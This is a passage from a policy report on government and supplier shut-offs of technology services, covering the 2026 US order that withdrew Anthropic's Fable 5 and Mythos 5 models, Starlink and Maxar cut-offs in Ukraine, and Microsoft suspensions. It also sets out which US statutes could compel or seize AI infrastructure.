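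Rozenshtein found the government's authority "facially plausible" but doubted that it justified a ban on all foreign access. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with the text of the letter available, called the legal basis novel and uncertain. The objections to treating access as an export look stronger than the arguments for it, but no court has ruled on them. The government was able to stop the service without a court ruling because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it kept the models on and turned out to be wrong about the law, so it switched them off.

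### What did customers lose?

Many customers probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and all of Anthropic's other models kept running. Customers had had little time to rebuild their businesses around it, and a firm that went back to the model it had used the week before would have kept nearly all its output. The withdrawal is therefore a poor test of what would happen if a supplier cut off a system that customers had relied on for years.

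Some customers described much greater harm. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It said it had "instantaneously" lost the main tool in its development work and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that it could never recover the lost time because its competitors move so fast. These claims come from a legal complaint, so Legion had a strong incentive to describe its losses as severe.

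Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), but it sued the government. It dropped the case by 7 July, after Lutnick had lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so the judge never had to decide whether the order was lawful.

For security, losing Mythos 5 may have mattered more than losing Fable 5. Some allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Attackers with another tool might still find weaknesses that defenders could no longer detect. Woodward and Rogoyski add that allied businesses and governments had no contractual remedy. But the public accounts don't identify any attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access.

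The shutdown was denial in the sense used earlier, and nothing on the public record suggests that officials also used it as leverage to demand something from Anthropic's customers. Nobody told Legion that it could have Fable 5 back if it handed over data or dropped a business partner.

The 26 June exemption did make such leverage possible. Lutnick now had a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5, and he reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios. An official who wanted a concession from one customer could threaten to remove it from the list without affecting anyone else's service. The 12 June order cut off every customer, so it was poorly suited to pressuring just one.

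The government did obtain commitments from Anthropic. Lutnick's second letter recorded the company's promise to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models. When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these promises partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation, and there is no proof that Lutnick made them a condition. But Anthropic had strong reasons to be agreeable while its best products were switched off, since it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only weeks before the order.

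### An urgent measure or an off switch without rules?

Christakis argued that the government used the wrong tool for a security aim. On his account, officials wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, and reportedly first asked Anthropic to do this voluntarily. They had no clear legal power to quickly stop Americans from using an American model. They could use export controls immediately, but those work by distinguishing foreigners from Americans. The focus on foreign nationals therefore came from the statute, and because the result affected Americans too, it was close to what officials had wanted.

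This reading explains the haste and the government's apparent willingness to let Americans lose the models. It is also consistent with the controls ending after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Christakis points out that European authorities would have felt pressure to act on a similar warning. He was answering politicians in France and elsewhere who had called the order a "kill switch" against Europe. On the evidence of 12 June, he was probably right to reject that charge.

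The partial exemption fits his account less well. According to Anthropic, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and four days later the company was still seeking permission to restore it to foreign partners. The only reason may have been the urgency of protecting American infrastructure. But during those four days, a hospital or bank could be worse off because it was outside the United States.

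The alternative reading is that the government showed it could shut down an AI model without any rules governing when it may do so. Lutnick disabled a commercial product worldwide through a private letter, with no stated reason, published standard or hearing, and he could change his mind at any time. According to CEPA, American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and the shutdown came within a day of another company's complaint. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities. It was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled against that step in August 2026. Customers could not know whether the next order would be a response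 to a real danger or to a dispute.

The two readings are compatible. Christakis focuses mainly on what officials intended, and he too criticised the secrecy, the short deadline and the lack of notice to allies. Even if the officials acted in good faith, the same procedure would let their successors act in bad faith. For a customer deciding how far to depend on an American model, the procedure probably matters more than the intentions, because it will still be there when the officials who used it in June have left.

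A civilian department acted under a trade statute, and no military officer gave orders to Anthropic's engineers, so the episode was not an example of military command. Christakis cites reporting that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, had received the finding about Fable 5 earlier but took no part in the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly applauded the order, which encouraged suspicions about its motive but did not show that he had any role in it.

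Meanwhile, the government was trying to protect itself from the same kind of interruption. A week before the letter, President Trump had signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security noted that the letter's order then made Anthropic cut off allied governments this way.

### Voluntary review and the delay of GPT-5.6

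On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed a much gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

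The order states that this part of it doesn't authorise mandatory licences for new models, but it preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic through export law without relying on the order. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he made it even less clear whether new models need government approval by saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026).

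OpenAI's experience that month shows how a voluntary process can work when the government also has a compulsory one available. The White House asked the company to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. No public order compelled OpenAI to delay the wider release, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it agreed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the limited release took place on 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial exemption. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that shouldn't become the long-term default.

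The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution, S&P Global reported. A developer may still refuse a review, but it has to consider that it might receive a letter like Anthropic's.

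The review was supposed to be ready by 1 August. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and said it was still unclear which models it covered. Meanwhile, six technology companies had signed a White House accord on controls and audits for frontier models. Its commitments are also voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

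A binding rule on remote access followed on 16 November, but it concerns computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a supplier of advanced chips knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or certain other countries. The limit is about the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A foreign data centre that later starts serving such a company may need permission for chips that are already installed.

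This rule is far more predictable than the June letter. It gives a numerical threshold and lists the countries concerned, and the public can comment until January 2027. Companies also have 90 days to adjust, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The licence requirement applies to the chips and their associated software and technology, so the bureau could regulate rented computing without deciding whether a model's answer to a prompt is an export.

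## What have other remote shut-offs shown?

Anthropic's customers lost access to two models after only three days. An army, an oil refiner and an international prosecutor have lost services they had relied on for much longer, and thieves have lost the use of stolen farm machines. Few of these cases involved AI, but in all of them someone other than the user kept technical control of a product or service already in use, as the supplier of a leased AI system does.

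### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, has had several disputed interruptions in Ukraine. Each user has a dish, or terminal, that works only while SpaceX lets it connect to the satellites. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. Soldiers use them to talk to each other, watch video from drones and steer some of the drones.

The first known shut-off over the battlefield came around 30 September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking land near Kherson. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage there, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround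 a Russian position in the town of Beryslav, which Ukraine took later. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error. Three people who knew of the order thought Musk feared a Russian nuclear response, but his reason and the length of the outage remain unclear.

A better-known story from the same month has weaker support. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage around Crimea to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk said the area had never had coverage and that he had only refused to provide it. Isaacson later conceded his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service can also make a plan fail, but it doesn't take away anything the user already had.

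In February 2025, the US government reportedly tried to use Starlink as leverage to gain access to Ukraine's minerals. Shalal and Roulette's *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals* cites three sources who said that American negotiators raised the possibility of a cut-off after President Volodymyr Zelenskyy turned down their first proposal. Musk denied the report, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal*, and the service stayed on. Ukraine soon agreed to terms. But the previous autumn it had itself suggested opening its minerals to allied investors, and it needed American support for much else, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much any threat to cut off Starlink mattered.

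A year later SpaceX cut off Russian troops, who had been using smuggled terminals. On 27 January 2026 a Russian drone, reportedly steered through Starlink, hit a passenger train and killed six people. Ukraine and SpaceX first blocked terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, and then every terminal Ukraine had not registered, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). Within a week, Ukrainian forces had retaken more than 200 square kilometres. *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (Thubron, 2026) describes how the Russians advertised for people inside Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names.

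On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals used by Ukraine's own forces suddenly lost their connections while moving. Many drone crews used Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink, because an ordinary terminal on a drone worked only up to 160 km/h. Ukrainian forces had received no warning, a presidential adviser said in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Within two days the Starshield terminals worked in motion again, but only up to about 160 km/h.

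The speed limit didn't affect terminals in trenches, but interceptor drones have to fly fast to catch Russian attack drones. Their crews risked losing the target if they flew slowly or the connection if they flew fast. Some units also reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110–120 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

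Full speed returned on 24 October. Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reported that by 12 November Zelenskyy was saying the restrictions were back. This time they applied along the front line and over Russian-held territory. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations* later quoted a Ukrainian diplomat as saying the matter was still unresolved.

Nobody has admitted giving the October order. Two US officials and a Western official said it came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), while a senior US official denied that the president had requested it. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reports that Musk made the decision himself after several conversations with the administration. Musk at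 first said that the US military and the president controlled Starshield's limits. Ten days later he accused Ukraine of violating the civilian service's terms by using it for drone strikes, and said that this "loophole" had now closed, but not who had closed it. Asked who had ordered the restrictions, President Trump replied, "I wouldn't tell you if I did know," according to KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026).

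The motive is also unclear. The US government was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, and had reportedly threatened to withhold intelligence and weapons. But the same presidential adviser said that the long-range drones that attack refineries fly at 70–90 km/h and don't rely on Starlink. A speed limit could not have stopped those attacks directly. Whoever imposed it may have wanted to pressure Ukraine, or only to enforce the terms of service.

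### Satellite images and office software

There is much less doubt about who suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images in March 2025. Maxar, an American satellite imaging company, said in a statement reported by Arab News that the US government had suspended accounts that some Ukrainians held through a US government programme. Ukrainians had used Maxar's images to follow Russian troops and assess damage. The notice sent to users mentioned only an "administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025). Access returned on 12 March, less than a week after Maxar's statement and a day after American and Ukrainian negotiators reached an agreement in Jeddah.

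Maxar said that each customer decides how to share the data it buys. The customer here was the US government, which stopped sharing the data with Ukraine. Ukraine was in a similar position to the warehouse that gets its AI model through a chain of contracts that other companies signed.

Microsoft's shut-off of services to Nayara Energy also followed government action, but no government appears to have ordered it. Nayara is an Indian refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union placed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended its services to the refiner. Nayara said that it had fully paid for its licences and could no longer access its own data, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It arranged temporary email through an Indian company, Rediff, but still could not access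 its old messages and files, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* (2025).

Nayara also sued Microsoft, accusing it of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). The Delhi High Court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the EU, which suggests that the sanctions left it some choice. The case ended there, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

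Nayara's output fell that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The production figures therefore don't measure the effect of losing email and files.

American sanctions led to a similar dispute at the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both accounts could be true,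 since one concerns a single official's account and the other the whole institution, but it remains unclear who disconnected him. Later that year, despite new promises from Microsoft to its European customers, the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

In September 2025, Microsoft chose to disable some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The *Guardian* had reported in August that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, found evidence for parts of the report, and disabled the services, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August article, so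 it still had them after the shut-off.

### Tractors, buses and robots

In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of them travelled more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. It is unclear whether the dealer or the manufacturer did this. As with the hypothetical warehouse robots, taking the machines did not give the thieves control of them. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, also said that the thieves were looking for experts to get round the lock. A locked combine harvester could still be worth something as spare parts.

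In 2025, the Oslo transport company Ruter tested a Chinese electric bus made by Yutong and a bus made by the Dutch company VDL in a mine, where outside signals couldn't interfere. It found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the battery and power systems. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable, but it couldn't steer it. Ruter inferred this from the access it found. Nobody switched off a bus, so the test is weaker evidence than an actual remote shut-off would be. Yutong said it followed the law and used the data for maintenance.

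The robot cases also show what intruders could do. In August 2025, the security researcher BobDaHacker showed that outsiders could send commands to the Chinese company Pudu's robots, which carry food in restaurants and supplies in hospitals. Pudu's servers checked that a user had a valid login but not whether the robot belonged to that user, so an intruder could cancel a robot's job or send it somewhere else. Pudu later fixed the flaw. A month later, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a way to take control of several Unitree robots, including two humanoids, over Bluetooth. An infected robot could then infect others nearby.

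These security flaws gave outsiders control that neither company intended. But the Pudu flaw worked through the company's normal command channel, so Pudu itself could presumably have done the same things. There seems to be no public case yet of a government ordering a supplier to stop or redirect a customer's industrial, delivery or humanoid robots.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who ordered it | What stopped | How long | What the user did | Main dispute |
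|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, Kherson, 2022 | Musk, reportedly | At least 100 terminals | Unknown | Asked the Pentagon for an explanation | SpaceX calls the report inaccurate |
| Farm machines, Melitopol, 2022 | Dealer or manufacturer | Stolen machines | Unknown | Looked for a way round the lock | One unnamed source |
| Starlink, February 2025 | US negotiators, reportedly | Nothing (threat only) | None | Agreed to minerals terms | Musk denied the report |
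| Maxar, March 2025 | US government | Images from a US programme | Under a week | Negotiated | Little |
| Prosecutor's email, 2025 | Unclear, after US sanctions | One official's account | No known return | Changed provider | Who disconnected him |
| Nayara, July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Email, messaging, files | About a week | Found stopgap email and sued | Whether sanctions required it |
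| Israeli unit, September 2025 | Microsoft | Some storage and AI services | No known return | Had already moved its data | How much the unit lost |
| Starlink, Russian forces, 2026 | Ukraine and SpaceX | Unregistered terminals | No announced end | Sought false registrations | How long the effect lasted |
| Starshield, Ukraine, 2026 | White House or Musk | Fast-moving connections | About ten days, then again in November | Appealed to Washington and SpaceX | Who ordered it, and why |
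| Yutong buses, 2025 | Nobody | Nothing (ability only) | None | Tested the buses | Whether Yutong would use its access |
| Pudu and Unitree robots, 2025 | Nobody | Nothing (ability only) | None | Researchers published the flaws | Whether anyone had exploited them |

These cases are a biased sample. Reporters hear about a shut-off when the user is famous, at war or willing to sue, but seldom hear about a private threat that worked. A customer that expects to give in will usually do so before it loses the service, so the threats that suppliers or governments carry out are disproportionately the ones that failed. Daniel Drezner made this argument about economic sanctions in 2003. The table shows what shut-offs look like, but not how common they are or how often threats succeed.

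### Who was responsible?

The Maxar suspension is the only case here in which the supplier's own government clearly gave the order. Ukraine's government wanted Russian forces cut off, but it worked with SpaceX to do it. The Israeli case is the clearest example of a company making the decision itself. In the Nayara case, a government placed sanctions on the customer, and the supplier had to decide what the sanctions required. A supplier in that position has good reason to be too strict, because a penalty for breaking sanctions could cost it far more than losing one customer. The government may then get a wider shut-off than it asked for, and it can also deny having ordered one.

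That makes it hard for the customer to know whom to ask for help. Nayara could sue Microsoft in an Indian court, but Zelenskyy told his ministries to work with both the Americans and SpaceX, according to the Associated Press' *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026). He said SpaceX appeared to have imposed the November limits, even though Secretary of State Marco Rubio had assured him that Starshield was more under the US government's control.

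Uncertainty about who ordered a shut-off also weakens it as leverage, because the customer may not know whose demand to meet. But an official who fears a public backlash may accept a weaker threat so that they can blame the company.

### How quickly did service return?

Suppliers restored access quickly once the decision was made. Maxar's and Nayara's users had access again within about a week, and Ukraine's drones regained their full speed overnight. This would make sense if a supplier can reverse a cut-off by changing the same setting back. The supplier can also repeat the cut-off just as easily, as Ukraine found in November.

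Khan and the Israeli unit did not get their service back. Khan changed email provider, and the unit had already moved its data elsewhere. Neither had to rebuild a whole business around a new supplier, so switching would probably be harder for a firm that runs on leased AI systems. Nayara is a more useful warning because it got basic email working while Microsoft's was off, but couldn't read years of correspondence until Microsoft restored its access. A fallback that can't open old records, such as contracts, covers only part of the loss.

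### Did any cut-off win a concession?

The Maxar suspension is the best candidate. Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire at Jeddah and regained access to the satellite images the next day. But the US government had also stopped weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing, so this was a joint threat in Clayton and colleagues' sense, and the images were probably the smallest part of it.

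The October speed limit hasn't produced such a result so far. Ukrainian forces were still attacking Russia's oil industry in mid-November, when the Associated Press reported a hit on a refinery in Tatarstan. Korshak (2026), in *Nov. 6 2026, Day 1,717*, a newsletter on the war, says that Zelenskyy offered on 1 November to stop the refinery attacks for a month in return for Patriot missiles, though Korshak didn't consider the offer serious. If this account is right, Ukraine was still bargaining over the attacks, which suggests that it hadn't given in.

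The sanctions on Khan didn't make the court drop its case against Israeli leaders. In July 2025, its judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the arrest warrants. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its services, but it couldn't stop the unit from using another supplier's.

The cut-off against Russian forces in February 2026 had the clearest effect. Ukraine and SpaceX wanted to disconnect the Russians from the internet, not to bargain with them, and they largely succeeded. In this small sample, remote shut-offs look more reliable for taking something away from an opponent than for changing the opponent's decisions.

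### How Europe responded to GPS

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is the longest-running response to a possible shut-off. The US military runs GPS and used to deliberately blur the signal for civilians, which could cause position errors of up to 100 metres. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, partly because Europe's transport would otherwise depend on a foreign military service. President Bill Clinton ended the blurring in May 2000, and in 2007 the US government said its next generation of satellites would not be capable of it. Europe went ahead with Galileo anyway. The US military could still deny the GPS signal in a particular region, and European governments had no say in when it would.

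American officials initially opposed Galileo because they feared its signals would interfere with military GPS. The two sides agreed in 2004 to make the systems compatible. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, nearly 18 years after the Commission proposed it and long after the blurring that had helped to justify it had ended.

Compatibility mattered for Europe too when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019. Most users noticed nothing because their receivers also used GPS. A phone can receive signals from both systems at almost no extra cost. Using two AI suppliers is harder, because a firm has to pay both and check that its software works with each.

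Building an alternative also put a new party in control of access. Britain had helped pay for and build Galileo, but after voting to leave the EU it lost its role in developing the system's encrypted service for governments and armed forces.

Ukraine has had much less time than Europe had. In March 2025, after the reported threat over minerals, the French satellite company Eutelsat was in talks with the EU about providing Ukraine with internet service. Eutelsat had some 600 satellites in low orbit and Starlink had about 7,000, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Telecoms company Eutelsat in talks with EU to provide satellite internet* (2025). Starlink had more than 11,000 by October 2026, and a month later Kuragina explained in *Tethered to Starlink* (2026) why Ukraine still couldn't easily leave it.

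## Which laws let a government command or take over private AI infrastructure?

Few of the people behind those shut-offs had to name a law that allowed them. A government that wants to command a supplier openly does need one. American officials would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for steel mills, telegraph offices and foreign enemies, and some of these fit AI much better than others. (Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, can stop a company from serving foreigners but can't make it serve the army.)

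| Power | When the president can use it | Cloud computing | A model's behaviour | A robot fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | When the president judges it necessary for national defence | Yes, for existing services | Doubtful | New robots and fleet services |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war; for radio, other emergencies too | Network links, perhaps data centres | No | Radio links only |
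| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency with a foreign source | Mainly service to foreigners | Probably not | Mainly foreign-owned robots |
| Plant seizure, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company fails to fill a compulsory military order | Doubtful | No | The factory, not robots in use |

### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the government issue priority orders. Such an order to an AI company would get the government the same product as other customers, but ahead of them. Commerce Department regulations divide these orders into two ranks. A company that receives one can pass the priority on to its suppliers, so an order to a cloud company may also move that company up a chip maker's queue. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that agencies regularly use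 priority orders, including for software.

Under Title I, the president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. The Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, described the allocation power's wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". But he found that officials had barely used allocation since Korea, so courts have said little about its limits.

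The president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act in peacetime, and only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. The president must make two further findings, at least before controlling the general distribution of a material to civilians: that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would cause serious hardship in the civilian market. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a bill that would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The change might not restrain a president much, because presidents often declare national emergencies and keep them in force for years.

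AI companies would struggle to argue that the Defense Production Act doesn't apply to them at all. President Biden's 2023 order used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, though Trump has since rescinded it. It is harder to say whether Title I of the act covers a model's behaviour. Rozenshtein examined that question while the Defense Secretary was threatening to use the act against Anthropic.

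Rozenshtein distinguished two demands. In the first, the government wants the existing model without the supplier's contractual limits on its use. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms. The supplier could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers no customer a version without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power gave the government a slightly stronger argument.

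In the second, the government wants the supplier to retrain the model to do things it now refuses to do, which looks much more like a new product. Some agencies have claimed that they can make a company produce things it doesn't ordinarily make, but Baker thought Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. But the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, which might cover retraining.

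The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in courts' other powers, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order. The Defense Production Act does let the government compel companies, so the government would have a stronger case against an AI company. The company could also argue that forcing it to retrain a model violates its freedom of speech, and no court has settled whether training a model counts as speech.

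Title I also excludes contracts of employment, so the government can order a company to do the work but can't use a priority order to conscript its engineers. A company that objected would probably comply under protest and, within days, ask a judge to suspend the order. The maximum fine for wilful disobedience is $10,000, which is trivial for a cloud company, but its executives could also go to prison for up to a year.

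Title I could give the army priority for new robots and for the fleet service that steers them, but it probably doesn't let soldiers take robots from a warehouse. The original act had a separate title for requisitioning property, which Congress allowed to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress repealed the expired title in 2009, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2023).

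Title I is temporary and currently expires on 11 December 2026. That date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap legislation that Trump signed in early September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the powers that the signed legislation extends. Congress could easily miss the new deadline. The Defense Production Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and also from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all of the Gulf War's fighting.

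### Powers over networks and foreign property

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close radio stations, or have a government department run them, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president can do the same with wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, and that power ends at most six months after the war or threat ends. The owners receive compensation in both cases.

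The act's definition of wire communication includes the facilities and services "incidental to" transmission, so it covers the cables between a warehouse and the data centre that plans its robots' routes. A cloud company could object that running a model is computation and isn't incidental to sending a message. The government might answer that the same building does both. Even if the government won, control of a communications facility would be a strange basis for rewriting the software inside it.

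President Franklin Roosevelt used the radio power in the Second World War, when the government closed amateur stations. No president appears to have used section 706 against an internet service. Using it to stop a robot fleet would be clumsy, because closing the mobile network would also disconnect everyone else nearby.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions, including those on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block or compel dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

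Officials already treat renting American computing power to foreigners as covered by this act. In January 2021, Trump used it to order rules that would require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed such rules in 2024. The act would be harder to use against a purely American cloud contract, because the government would have to find a foreign interest in the property.

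In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority would not read that word as a power to tax. Rozenshtein took the ruling as a warning to officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. Courts' scepticism of such claims is known as the *major questions doctrine*, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation of the text.

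The ruling left in place the president's power to freeze assets and prohibit transactions, so the government can probably still order an American cloud company to stop serving a particular foreign firm. But a special levy on cloud services sold abroad would face the same objection as the tariffs.

Two other limits matter for AI. The act protects the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that protection to block restrictions on TikTok. An AI company could argue that a model's answers deserve the same protection. The act also allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part or helped, so a president couldn't use it to confiscate an American company's data centre.

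### Seizing a plant

Under 50 U.S.C. 3816, which comes from the 1948 law on military conscription, the president can place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. If the company doesn't fill the order, the president can seize the plant and run it to produce those goods. The government pays a fair price for the goods or a fair rent for the plant. Refusing the order is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

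This statute covers goods, so it would fit a robot factory that rejected an army order well but fits a data centre badly, because a data centre mainly sells a service. The government might claim that a trained model is an article and the data centre a facility that can produce it, but no court has considered that argument.

The statute has been useful even when the government seized nothing. In January 1991, while Title I was out of force, President George H. W. Bush relied on it and two similar laws so that agencies could keep giving military orders priority during the Gulf crisis. If Title I lapsed in December, the government would therefore still have some powers of this kind, though narrower ones.

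Harry Truman chose not to use the statute in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and that Truman had neither. He reasoned that command of the armed forces did not include the power to seize factories at home to keep them producing.

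Courts now rely more on the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress has done. A president who acts with its approval, express or implied, has the most power. If Congress has neither approved nor forbidden the action, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events as much as on legal theory. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Truman hadn't followed the laws Congress had passed on seizing property. Congress had also decided in 1947 against giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

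Woodrow Wilson's seizure of the railways in December 1917 was far larger than Truman's, but Congress had authorised it. A 1916 statute let him take over transport systems in wartime. Another, passed in March 1918, based the companies' payments on their average income over three earlier years and provided for the takeover to end. The government returned the railways in March 1920.

The legal record of plant seizures in the Second World War is more mixed. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt sent soldiers to take over a North American Aviation factory in California during a strike. He had little statutory authority to do so. Congress gave him a clearer power in 1943, which he later used against the retailer Montgomery Ward after it defied the government's labour board. A trial judge held in 1945 that the 1943 law concerned production and didn't cover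 a retailer, but an appeals court disagreed. The government returned the business before the Supreme Court could settle the question. A cloud company would probably argue, as Montgomery Ward did, that a law about production doesn't cover its business.

Under Jackson's scheme, a priority order for ordinary cloud services falls in the category where presidential power is strongest. A president who took over a data centre without relying on any statute would probably be in the weakest category, because Congress let the general requisition power lapse in 1953 and left only narrower ones. The government could argue that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding its use, which would move the case to the middle category, the "zone of twilight".

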